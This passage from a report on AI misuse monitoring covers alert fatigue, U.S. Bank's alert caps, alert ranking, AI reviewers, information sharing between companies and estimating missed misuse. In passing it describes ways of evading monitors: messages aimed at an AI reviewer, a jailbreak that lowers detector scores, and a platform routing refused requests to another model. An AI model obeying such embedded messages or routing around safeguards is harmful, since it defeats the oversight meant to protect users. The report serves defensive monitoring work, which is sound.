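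In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York to try to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If someone who got three reminders a visit accepted 25% of them, someone who got five would accept about 12%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

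Evidence is mixed on whether people become more likely to ignore alerts over time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding alerts as something that can become automatic. But Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time, though they also cite a study in which responses to another kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. There is better evidence that people ignore alerts because they receive too many, or too many repeats, than because time has passed.

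The 30% figure probably doesn't carry over to misuse reviewers, because handling alerts is their whole job, while a doctor's alerts interrupt other work. The finding about repeats is more useful. A company could combine all of an account's alerts into one case, so that reviewers don't make the same decision about the same user repeatedly.

Security analysts, who look for intruders in company networks, do work much closer to misuse review. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements from a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts came from real attacks, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. Misuse reviewers will see many similar alerts, such as one triggered by a teacher who asks for a sample scam message. A better classifier may not remove these alerts if the information that explains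 them lies outside the conversation.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the problem:

uninvestigated rate = alerts on which nobody made a decision ÷ all alerts

This measure exposes a shortage of reviewers that precision hides. If analysts read only the 100 most obvious cases, their precision could be excellent.

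### How U.S. Bank matched its alerts to its staff

U.S. Bank was the fifth-largest bank in the US when its parent company settled the criminal case in 2018. According to the statement of facts that the parent and the Department of Justice agreed on, the bank began using SearchSpace in 2004, a program that, in part, scored transactions each month for how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank had the program produce a fixed number of alerts rather than one for every score above a chosen level of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

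The bank also had 22 detection rules and capped the number of alerts from the six that usually produced the most. For several rules on wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers set off wire alerts, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. The 57,000 may include duplicates, but if it doesn't, over 99.8% of those customers were not reviewed.

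For much of the period, the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and competitors were poaching them with better pay. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". The bank was on course to file 47% more SARs and receive 123% more law enforcement inquiries than in 2007, while staffing had risen by 15.6%. The officer asked for a meeting to discuss hiring, got no answer and sent a similar memo four months later. Several months after that, the bank hired two more investigators.

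The bank knew that its caps were excluding suspicious activity because it was testing cases just below its thresholds. According to the 2009 memo, investigators had examined 47 such cases and filed SARs on 17, which is 36%, although the memo gave it as 26%. In the year to November 2011, the share of tested cases that led to SARs averaged between 30% and 80% on the four rules that the bank tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the average at 50%, so half of the cases just below the thresholds warranted a report to the authorities.

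Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing. According to the minutes, it did so because most of the suspicious customers would cross the threshold eventually. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed it. The parent company later agreed that the bank had stopped mainly because of the high rate of suspicious activity, which the bank lacked the resources to address.

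#### The 90-day rule

For 90 days after an alert on an account, U.S. Bank also blocked its detection rules from generating another, however suspicious the new activity was and whether or not the first alert had led to a SAR. According to FinCEN, a limited 2013 review of three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

The rule addressed a real problem, because people seem most inclined to ignore repeat alerts. But a launderer who passed one review could do almost anything for three months without those rules raising another alert. Adding new alerts to the existing case, and reopening it when the activity grew or changed, would have saved most of the same effort.

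Exclusions added to reduce false alarms tend to stay in place. Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security detection rules. Contributors added such exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Adding an exclusion immediately reduces the false alarms an analyst has to handle, but no one is responsible for removing it later.

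#### Discovery and penalties

A new anti-money-laundering officer, who arrived in 2012, ordered an end to the limit of 500. In February 2013 staff replaced it with score thresholds that looked ordinary in the settings but were chosen to produce about the same number. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610.

An independent check might have exposed this, and the OCC had recommended one as early as 2008. Instead, the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring him that signing was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The employee wrote that hiring outsiders would cost "tens of thousands". The chief compliance officer also deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the bank's chief executive. The caps came to light in 2014, after a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence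 of them.

A look-back at several six-month periods produced 24,179 further alerts and 2,121 late SARs, on transactions worth about $719 million. About 9% of those alerts led to a SAR, compared with half in the below-threshold tests. The look-back also covered other gaps, such as money transfers by people who weren't customers, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But the yield should fall as investigators move further below a threshold. At some point another investigator is no longer worth hiring, but U.S. Bank stopped far short of that point.

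In February 2018 the parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend charges as long as a company keeps to its terms. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million, the OCC $75 million and the Federal Reserve (2018) $15 million. Some of these sums counted towards others, and the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018) puts the total at $613 million. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000, noting that two subordinates had told him the caps made the system inadequate. By the time of the settlement, the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

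### Ranking the alerts

If reviewers can't read everything, they should read the most dangerous cases first. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues tested a way of ranking security alerts by what else has happened on the same computer or account (*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, 2026). A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one machine in a day may mean that someone has infected it and is stealing data.

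One method for ranking alerts gives an alert a higher score if the rule that triggered it is serious, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert occur close together, if that kind of alert is rare, and if it doesn't recur at regular intervals. Combining these factors gave an average AUC of 0.92 across eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the seriousness of the rule alone. In an AI service, an account with one flag each for malware, stolen passwords and phishing would probably rank above an account with 20 flags from a single overactive rule.

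The researchers did not test the ranking on human analysts, and most of their data came from test networks. A misuse monitor would also have to be careful not to rank unfamiliar harms too low, because an alert's level can have a large effect on whether people act on it. In a hospital prescription system, staff intercepted 97% of the prescriptions with mandatory alerts, 54% of those with warnings and 1% of those with reminders, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. The hospital gave higher levels to more serious problems, which explains part of the difference.

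Uetz and colleagues suggest that analysts work down the ranking until they run out of time. In practice, this caps review according to staffing, as U.S. Bank did. The cap is defensible only if the company also checks a sample of the alerts analysts didn't reach and acts on the result. It could commit in advance, for example, to hiring or reassigning reviewers if more than 5% of the sampled cases are real. Without such a commitment, managers can respond to bad results by ending the test, as U.S. Bank's did.

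### Planted cases, breaks and specialists

Planted cases can keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance. Airports already use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one, and identifies which screeners need more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets helped students find real ones. In one experiment, participants detected 68.0% of rare letters normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra letters and pointed them out afterwards. False alarms did not rise significantly. In another experiment, where people looked for both T and O, planting only Ts did not make them better at finding Os. A company that planted only fraud cases might therefore not make its reviewers any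 better at recognising weapons cases.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers received feedback improved detection, and those also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram. Giving every alert to two reviewers is expensive, but the filtered queue would need about 25 reviewers a day instead of 13.

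Planted cases also take up reviewers' time. Raising the share of real-looking cases in the unfiltered queue from 0.9% to 10% would take about 1,020 planted cases a day, enough work for another 21 reviewers. Real-looking cases already make up more than 10% of the filtered queue, so a few planted cases a day would be enough there, mainly to cover the rarest harms. The company also has to make sure that no planted case leads to a ban or a police report. Evans and colleagues handled this by waiting until a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, then revealing that it was planted.

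The findings on mind wandering suggest that reviewers should switch between tasks, for instance by spending part of the day on appeals or investigating a new scam. Short breaks are probably not enough. Fleck and Mitroff's program prompted people to rest after every 200 displays, and those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rare tools.

Specialist reviewers should be better at cases that need expert knowledge. A general reviewer may be unable to tell a routine virology question from a dangerous one, however much time they have. The decision can depend on who reads the alert. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, though the study can't show which group was right. Specialists also see more of their own subject, so cases that are extremely rare in the general queue are less rare in theirs.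 But those cases reach specialists only if the first detector or reviewer recognises the subject.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

The second detector in the staffing example could be a language model that reads the whole conversation and either closes the alert or passes it to a person. It could review the last alert of the day as carefully as the first.

We can be less sure that an AI reviewer would keep 95% of the real cases. In the Reflection AI study described earlier, a general language model with a written policy caught 72.7% of harmful passages. If an AI reviewer did no better, overall recall would fall from 90% to about 65%. It would probably do somewhat better, because the cases the first classifier flags are likely to be the more obvious ones. Anthropic's replay of its contractors' conversations gives more encouraging evidence on saving labour, since the model left only 1,197 transcripts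 for staff to consider. But Anthropic didn't publish a recall figure, so we don't know how many harmful conversations the model missed.

An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the detector. Every false alarm in the queue is a mistake the detector has already made, and a similar model may repeat it. Suppose the AI reviewer repeats the mistake on 20% of the false alarms and removes 95% of the rest. About 2,400 false alarms would then remain, and the company would need 52 human reviewers a day instead of 13. Using a model from a different developer might reduce the overlap, and so might giving the AI reviewer information the detector lacks, such as the account's history. Uetz and colleagues propose their ranking method as a baseline for language-model reviewers, which is a sensible test because the ranking takes almost no compute.

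As with self-assessment, a lie that fooled the chatbot may also fool the AI reviewer. A user could also include a message meant for the reviewer, such as a claim that the company has already approved the conversation.

Putting a person in charge of the AI reviewer doesn't fully solve these problems. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the person is looking for mistakes that occur in 2% of cases. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 31% of targets when targets were that rare. People may also come to approve whatever the AI recommends. To limit this, a company could have reviewers judge a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer, and plant some cases in which the AI's recommendation is wrong.

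An AI reviewer could reasonably close a low-risk alert by itself. But a person should read the full conversation before a user is banned or reported to the police, because an AI's summary may leave out the detail that shows the user was joking.

### Disturbing material

Some alerts concern the sexual abuse of children or detailed plans to kill someone, and reading them all day can do reviewers lasting harm. Much of this exposure is avoidable. Software can match known abuse images by their hashes, so nobody needs to look at them again. For new material, a reviewer could start from a written summary and keep images blurred unless the decision depends on them.

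Limits on daily exposure to disturbing material increase the number of reviewers a company needs. Suppose that 100 of the 586 filtered alerts are disturbing. At 10 minutes each, they take about 17 hours a day to review, which is enough work for two full-time reviewers. If nobody may spend more than two hours a day on them, the company needs nine. Having to train nine people to handle these cases well conflicts with the case for a small team of specialists. But if the company assigned all the disturbing alerts to two experts, it might get better decisions for a while and then lose both experts.

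Reviewers also need access to counselling and a way to move to other work without damaging their careers. Targets for cases closed per hour make the job harder because they discourage reviewers from pausing after a distressing case. They also encourage rushing, which leads to mistakes.

### What AI companies disclose about their reviewers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of human review cover who may read a conversation and what can happen afterwards. They don't give enough detail to work out how many alerts each reviewer handles or how long a typical case takes.

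Companies could publish the share of alerts they don't investigate, the median time per case and the share of real cases in samples from just below the alert threshold. The number of reviewers would be of little use without the number of alerts and the company's reasons for its thresholds. U.S. Bank's 30 investigators might have looked sufficient for 500 alerts a month, because the bank had limited alerts to the number its investigators could handle.

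## What can institutions tell one another about new forms of misuse?

A company that discovers a new scam can tell others how it works, pass on technical traces such as network addresses, or name the people it suspects. A description of the method stays useful longest and is the safest to share, but the recipient has to do the most work to use it. A name is easy to act on, but naming the wrong person does the most harm. Banks share all three, often under laws that protect them from lawsuits. AI companies mostly share descriptions and traces, have less consistent legal protection, and have published little evidence of how much misuse this sharing stops.

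### Descriptions, traces and names

Suppose the AI service that found the lost-pet scam wants to warn a competitor:

| What it shares | Example | What the competitor can do | How long it stays useful | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typology | Fraudsters claim to have found an injured pet and ask for a vet's fee | Build a detector, brief reviewers | Months or years | Low |
| Technical indicator | The payment link in the messages, or the network address the accounts used | Search its logs for the same gang | Hours to weeks | Moderate, because an address can identify a person |
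| Named customer | The account holder's name, email address and card details | Find the same person's accounts | Until the person takes a new identity | High, under privacy, confidentiality and defamation law |

The lifetimes are rough, but Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows how quickly an indicator can go out of date. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer detected it. A digital fingerprint of the old file would then have been useless to anyone who received it. A description of the group's methods would have stayed useful for longer. One method, which stayed the same when the agents rewrote the malware, was to break into companies that run hotel wifi and redirect guests to pages offering malware.

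Indicators can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The misuse appeared to come from the keys' owners, so a company that shared those account names as suspects would have accused the victims.

### How banks share

The Financial Action Task Force publishes typology reports based on cases that governments send it. Its September 2020 report on cryptocurrency drew on more than 100 cases from 2017 to 2020. Comparing cases from many countries helps separate a common pattern from one gang's habits, but some of these cases were about three years old by the time banks could read about them.

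FinCEN's advisories are quicker, and FinCEN also uses them to request information from banks. In February 2023 it issued an alert about thieves who steal cheques from the post, alter them and pay them in. It listed warning signs and asked banks to include the term "FIN-2023-MAILTHEFT" in any related SAR, so that analysts could find the reports with one search. Over the next six months, 841 institutions filed 15,417 reports, covering more than $688 million. These filings are good evidence that banks read the alert, but weaker evidence that it exposed crime that banks would otherwise have missed, because they would have reported many of the same cheques as ordinary fraud.

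Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets one bank ask another about a customer, which neither of the other two channels does. If a customer receives a series of odd transfers from another bank, the two banks can compare what they know, including names. The law protects them from civil lawsuits over this sharing if both have registered with FinCEN, keep the information secure, and use it only for permitted purposes, such as deciding whether to file a SAR. The second bank can decline to answer, and neither bank can tell the other that a SAR exists.

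The UK includes the police in its Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which began in 2015. Investigators can discuss named suspects with more than 40 financial institutions, which then search their own records. A 2013 law allows the banks to give information to the National Crime Agency. The agency credits the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations, which contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of more than £86 million. That is the best published result of any of these partnerships, though nobody knows how many of the arrests would have happened without the taskforce.

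Singapore's platform, COSMIC, went live in April 2024 with six large banks. It covers the abuse of companies, the abuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank may share a customer's details only if the customer's warning signs pass a set threshold. It can then ask another bank for information, volunteer its own, or put the customer on a watchlist that the other members can see. Each bank must still assess the customer for itself.

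Five Dutch banks went much further than Singapore's, which start with a customer who already seems suspicious. In 2020 the Dutch banks set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland to pool their business customers' payments, with names replaced by codes, and look for suspicious chains of transfers that no bank could see alone. The Dutch data protection authority objected that a bill to expand joint monitoring would allow mass surveillance. The banks cut the project back in 2024, after the EU adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that largely restricts this kind of sharing to higher-risk customers. An AI equivalent would pool conversations from several companies and would probably face even stronger objections.

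### From a police case to a bank rule

In 2012 British police visited a registered sex offender and found evidence that he had paid to watch child abuse streamed live from the Philippines. The case grew into a joint operation with Australian and US investigators, announced in January 2014. People who pay for this crime tend to send small, frequent payments to the Philippines or its neighbours, where they have no obvious family or business.

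AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, sued the Australian bank Westpac in November 2019. According to the lawsuit, Westpac had known about the risk of payments for child exploitation since at least 2013, from AUSTRAC's guidance and its own risk assessments. But it did not introduce a suitable automated scenario until June 2018, and then only for LitePay, its service for small international payments. Westpac spotted suspicious payments on one account of a customer who had already served a prison sentence for child exploitation, but it did not promptly review the customer's other accounts. The customer kept sending money through channels that had no suitable scenario. In 2020 Westpac agreed to pay A$1.3 billion, largely for other failures, such as not reporting millions of international transfers.

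AUSTRAC had shared the typology and Westpac understood it, but Westpac's first working rule still took about five years. If a sharing scheme were measured only by the number of warnings sent, this case would have counted as a success. It would be more useful to ask each recipient when it started to detect the new pattern, and on which products.

### What AI companies share

Much of what AI companies share about misuse is in public threat reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025. Anthropic's September report covers seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so the report is a poor guide to which kinds of misuse are common.

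A separate Anthropic study is closer to a banking typology because it draws on many cases. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated their attacks with AI rather than for their technical skill, and Anthropic updated its classifiers and probes to reflect this. Another company could use the same finding to update its own monitors without learning who any of the users were.

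Private sharing runs mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, including suspected attackers and technical indicators; and worrying new capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that exchanging collections of jailbreaks and details of vulnerabilities has helped members improve their safeguards. It doesn't report how many items they shared or how much misuse they stopped as a result.

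The agreement focuses on large-scale dangers, especially advanced hacking and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute calls the agreement's scope narrow. The lost-pet scam is not unique to advanced AI and doesn't threaten anyone's life, so the company that found it would probably have to contact its competitors directly. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with developers who aren't members.

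#### Links with governments

Governments have announced several channels, but most concern attacks on computer systems. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres, which pass warnings about hackers among their members. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), the plan was still under discussion in February 2026, and the official responsible knew of no completion date. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, had argued for using existing centres instead in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

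In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks and hospitals, share information about software flaws (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*). This helps a hospital fix its software before an attack, but it isn't designed to tell one AI company that another has banned a group of fraudsters. In August an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans for another information exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

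The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, could eventually fill some of the gap. Its signatories committed themselves to information sharing and early warning, and described rapid alert systems as essential. But in the detailed wording, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they only recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did not create an alert system or set a date for one. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the Forum's other three members are not on the Dutch government's list.

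### What a competitor could do with Anthropic's report

One fraud described in Anthropic's September report shows what publishing a case can achieve. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 fake personas that sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio also hired real people for video calls to reassure users who had become suspicious.

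Anthropic published the studio's web domains, the network address of a server that carried its traffic, the address of its main system, two identifiers for its mobile apps and the names of ten of the apps. Another AI company could search its records for all of these within hours. A match from April would be strong evidence, because Anthropic listed only infrastructure it believed the studio controlled. A match several months later would be weaker, because somebody else might be using the address by then.

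The other company could do much less to catch a similar studio with different servers. The instructions the studio gave Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud, so a classifier couldn't learn to spot it from the text. The company could look for accounts that run thousands of invented people at once. In this case, each invented person sent an average of about 36 messages a day. But an honest companion service, whose users know they are talking to an AI, might look the same. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to download the app or read its advertising.

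A bank would get even less from the report. The apps could send customers to outside payment processors, but the published indicators don't include the processors or the studio's bank accounts, so a bank would have nothing to look for in its payment records. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of how the apps avoided app-store checks, and gave other AI developers the details relevant to their models. This is a sensible way to divide the information, and it would be natural to include banks or payment companies too.

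A biological case is a stronger argument for private sharing. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

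The competitor might therefore have received mostly the requests that Claude would have refused, without the ordinary work that would have put them in context. Anthropic's public report describes this method but doesn't name the platform, so a competitor that had only the report would know what to look for but not where. Anthropic shared its findings privately with the affected developers and governments. It also banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and was soon using new subscriptions under new identities. By then, a list of the old account names would have been of little use.

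### Does publishing teach offenders?

Criminals can learn from a typology what investigators have noticed. The dating-app studio could read Anthropic's report, replace its servers and rename its apps. New offenders could copy the idea of hiring a few real people to make the fake ones more convincing.

Companies can reduce this risk by publishing the general pattern and sending the details only to those who need them, as Anthropic did with the app-store tricks. Similarly, banks know from FinCEN's alerts what stolen cheques look like, but keep their own thresholds secret. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because offenders learn they have been detected when they lose their accounts. The Russian group, for example, could tell without a public report that its malware no longer worked. Publishing is riskier when a company describes a weakness it hasn't yet fixed, and in that case it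 should normally warn other developers before publishing.

### Competition and privacy law

Competition law mainly forbids companies from coordinating on matters such as prices and customers, rather than from warning each other about crime. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to concern them. A joint list of people whom no AI company will serve would be legally riskier because it could look like an agreement to boycott them, so each company should decide for itself whom to ban. The Forum says its system is designed to comply with competition law and protect members' intellectual property.

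Privacy is a harder problem. AI companies have no equivalent of section 314(b), which gives banks broad protection when they share the names of customers they suspect. The nearest US law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains that the act allows companies to exchange indicators of cyber threats and protects them from liability for doing so. The act would cover the address of a server that sends out malware, but probably not a virologist's prompts or the name of a lost-pet scammer.

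Even that protection is due to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long-term renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A company's lawyers are unlikely to approve a permanent sharing system that relies on a law with such an uncertain future.

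The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) calls for clearer legal protection. The banking laws suggest that this protection should have conditions. It could cover companies that share only what the recipient needs, record what they share and delete it after a set time. Typologies need little of this protection, so companies can share more of them without waiting for Congress.

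### Errors that spread

If AI companies copied each other's bans, one company's mistake could shut a user out of all of them, as happened to Alida with Maryland's banks.

Suppose one company shares the names of 1,000 suspects and is right about 900 of them. Suppose also that all 1,000 have accounts with five other companies. If those companies ban everyone on the list, the 100 innocent people lose 500 accounts in total. If each company instead looks for evidence on its own service, and wrongly confirms the suspicion for 5% of the innocent people, they lose 25 accounts. The extra checks take time and will miss some offenders who behave well on their other accounts, but that tradeoff seems reasonable for most kinds of fraud.

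If company A warns company B about a user and B flags the account because of the warning, A may later hear about the flag and mistake it for independent evidence. Every shared warning should therefore record its source, supporting evidence and expiry date. If the sender learns that a warning was wrong, every recipient needs a correction, and the user needs a way to appeal to all of them without having to find out who they are.

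### Companies that take without giving

A company that shares information pays for the investigation and takes the legal risk, while its competitors benefit. It may also get worse publicity than companies that keep quiet. After Anthropic published its September report, ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) carried a headline about biological weapons. A competitor with the same problem would have avoided that headline by not publishing a report.

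A sharing group could reserve its most detailed information for members that contribute. But if it counted contributions, members could meet their quota with trivial warnings, much as banks file SARs to protect themselves. It would be better to judge warnings by whether they helped recipients find misuse. Excluding companies could also leave them easier to abuse, and offenders move to whichever service is easiest to abuse. Anthropic reports that staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu, who were trying to copy the hacking abilities of US models, switched from Claude Fable to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. A group could instead give typologies to every developer and restrict only the indicators and names.

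Some developers would be hard to include in any group that shares information about misuse. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts to copy its models' abilities, so it probably wouldn't want to tell them how it detects fake accounts. But those companies may see misuse that nobody else does.

### Hearing nothing back

Banks rarely learn whether their reports were useful. The UK's taskforce partly avoids this problem because police and bankers work on the same case and can discuss what they find. AI companies that send findings to governments may also get little feedback, since police often can't discuss an open investigation.

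Companies that receive a warning about misuse can at least reply to the sender. After the chikungunya case, Anthropic could see that the operator had returned to Claude, but only the other developers could tell whether the refused requests had reached their models. For a reply to be useful, the recipient needs to report only whether it found a match, whether the match turned out to be harmful, and whether it already knew about it. Such a reply identifies no customer, and it would show the sender which of its warnings were worth the effort.

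## How can the misuse that a monitor misses be measured?

A company can only roughly estimate how much misuse its monitor misses, because nearly every method depends on somebody eventually recognising the misuse. Combining several methods can show that a monitor has failed badly, but it can't prove that a monitor catches almost all of a very rare harm.

The number of alerts is a poor guide. Suppose reviewers at the invented AI service confirm 90 harmful conversations a day in March but only 45 a day in June. The true amount of misuse is:

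harmful conversations = confirmed cases ÷ recall

Suppose a monitor that catches 90% of misuse (its recall) goes from finding 90 cases a day to 45. If recall is still 90%, misuse has halved, from 100 conversations a day to 50. If recall has fallen to 45%, there are still 100 a day, and the monitor now misses 55 of them instead of 10. Managers would see the same 45 cases either way, so to tell which has happened, the company has to look at conversations the monitor didn't flag or test the monitor on cases whose correct labels the company already knows.

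### Random samples

The most direct method is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 and find nothing harmful. The highest plausible rate of missed misuse, p, is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Here n is the number of conversations read. For 10,000 conversations, this 95% upper bound is about 3 in 10,000. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, that allows for up to about 3,000 misses a day, compared with 90 harmful conversations caught. The sample is therefore consistent with a recall of either 90% or 3%.

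To bring the bound down to 10 misses a day, reviewers would have to read a sample of 3 million conversations and find no harmful ones. At 10 minutes per conversation, that would take about 284 reviewers a year. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, the bound for the smaller sample rises from 3,000 to about 4,300 misses a day.

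Random sampling is much better at showing that a monitor is bad than that it is good. If a new scam accounted for 5,000 unflagged conversations a day, a sample of 10,000 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Even one harmful conversation in the sample is alarming, because it implies, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses at least 50 a day.

A company can get a tighter bound by sampling where misuse is likely. If 100,000 of the day's conversations concern computer security, finding no missed misuse in a sample of 10,000 of them puts an upper bound of about 30 a day on the misses in that group. That bound doesn't cover the other 9.9 million conversations. To measure misuse that people split into harmless-looking pieces, the company needs to sample whole accounts instead of single conversations.

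Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a miss. Anthropic points out that for hacking, this depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which the conversation may not reveal. If reviewers find two clearly harmful conversations and eight doubtful ones in 10,000, the estimate is 2,000 misses a day without the doubtful cases and 10,000 with them. The company should publish both figures, because if it published only the lower one, it could improve its apparent recall by calling more cases doubtful.

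A language model could read far more conversations than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the two-stage search of 481 million test transcripts mentioned earlier. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. Reading 3 million unflagged conversations is feasible this way, but the result covers only misuse that the model detects. People could check a random sample of the model's work to correct for its mistakes, as in the methods for estimating accuracy described earlier, but that sample is again too small to contain rare harms.

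### Just below the threshold

Below-threshold testing means reviewing cases that fall just short of the alert threshold, where misses are easiest to find. A bank that raises an alert at $40,000 in weekly cash deposits would review some of the customers who deposited between $35,000 and $40,000, and could find the one who deposited $36,000.

The lost-pet detector shows how much more efficient this is. With a threshold of 0.80, it misses about 30 scam conversations a day. Some 3,400 conversations score between 0.50 and 0.80, and about 20 of the missed ones are among them. If reviewers read 340 of the 3,400 at random, they should find about two:

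estimated misses in the band = conversations in the band × harmful cases found ÷ conversations read = 3,400 × 2 ÷ 340 = 20

With only two cases found, the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to about 70. But a random sample of 340 conversations from the whole service would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any case of the scam.

A high yield means the threshold excludes many cases worth investigating, as at U.S. Bank, where half of the tested cases warranted a report. Reviewers can then test successively lower bands until they find few such cases. Regular tests should also give early warning of gradual drift, because when scammers reword their requests a little at a time, the scores pass through the tested band before falling to zero.

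The other 10 missed conversations in the example score below 0.50, so this test never includes them. They might be in a language that the detector handles badly. A new jailbreak can also drop all of a gang's conversations from well above the threshold to near zero, so that none fall in the range the test covers. The below-threshold yield would then stay flat, or even fall, while the monitor got much worse.

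One remedy is to sample every score but sample high scores more heavily, then weight each find by how unlikely the company was to pick it:

estimated misses = sum, over the harmful cases found, of 1 ÷ chance of selection

Suppose the company reads 10% of the conversations in the band and 0.01% of those below it, which is about 1,340 a day. Each case of misuse found in the band then stands for 10 misses, and each one found below it stands for 10,000. If reviewers find two cases in the band and one below it, the estimate is 10,020 misses. Nearly all of that estimate comes from one conversation, so it would be misleading to quote the figure as if it were precise. But that conversation is also the most valuable find, because it shows a kind of misuse the detector can't catch.

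### Planted cases

The company can get around the rarity of misuse by supplying the harmful cases itself. Staff write conversations that the monitor should catch, send them through the service and count how many it misses. If it misses none of 300, the upper bound on the miss rate for such cases is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If it misses 30, the rate is probably between 7% and 14%.

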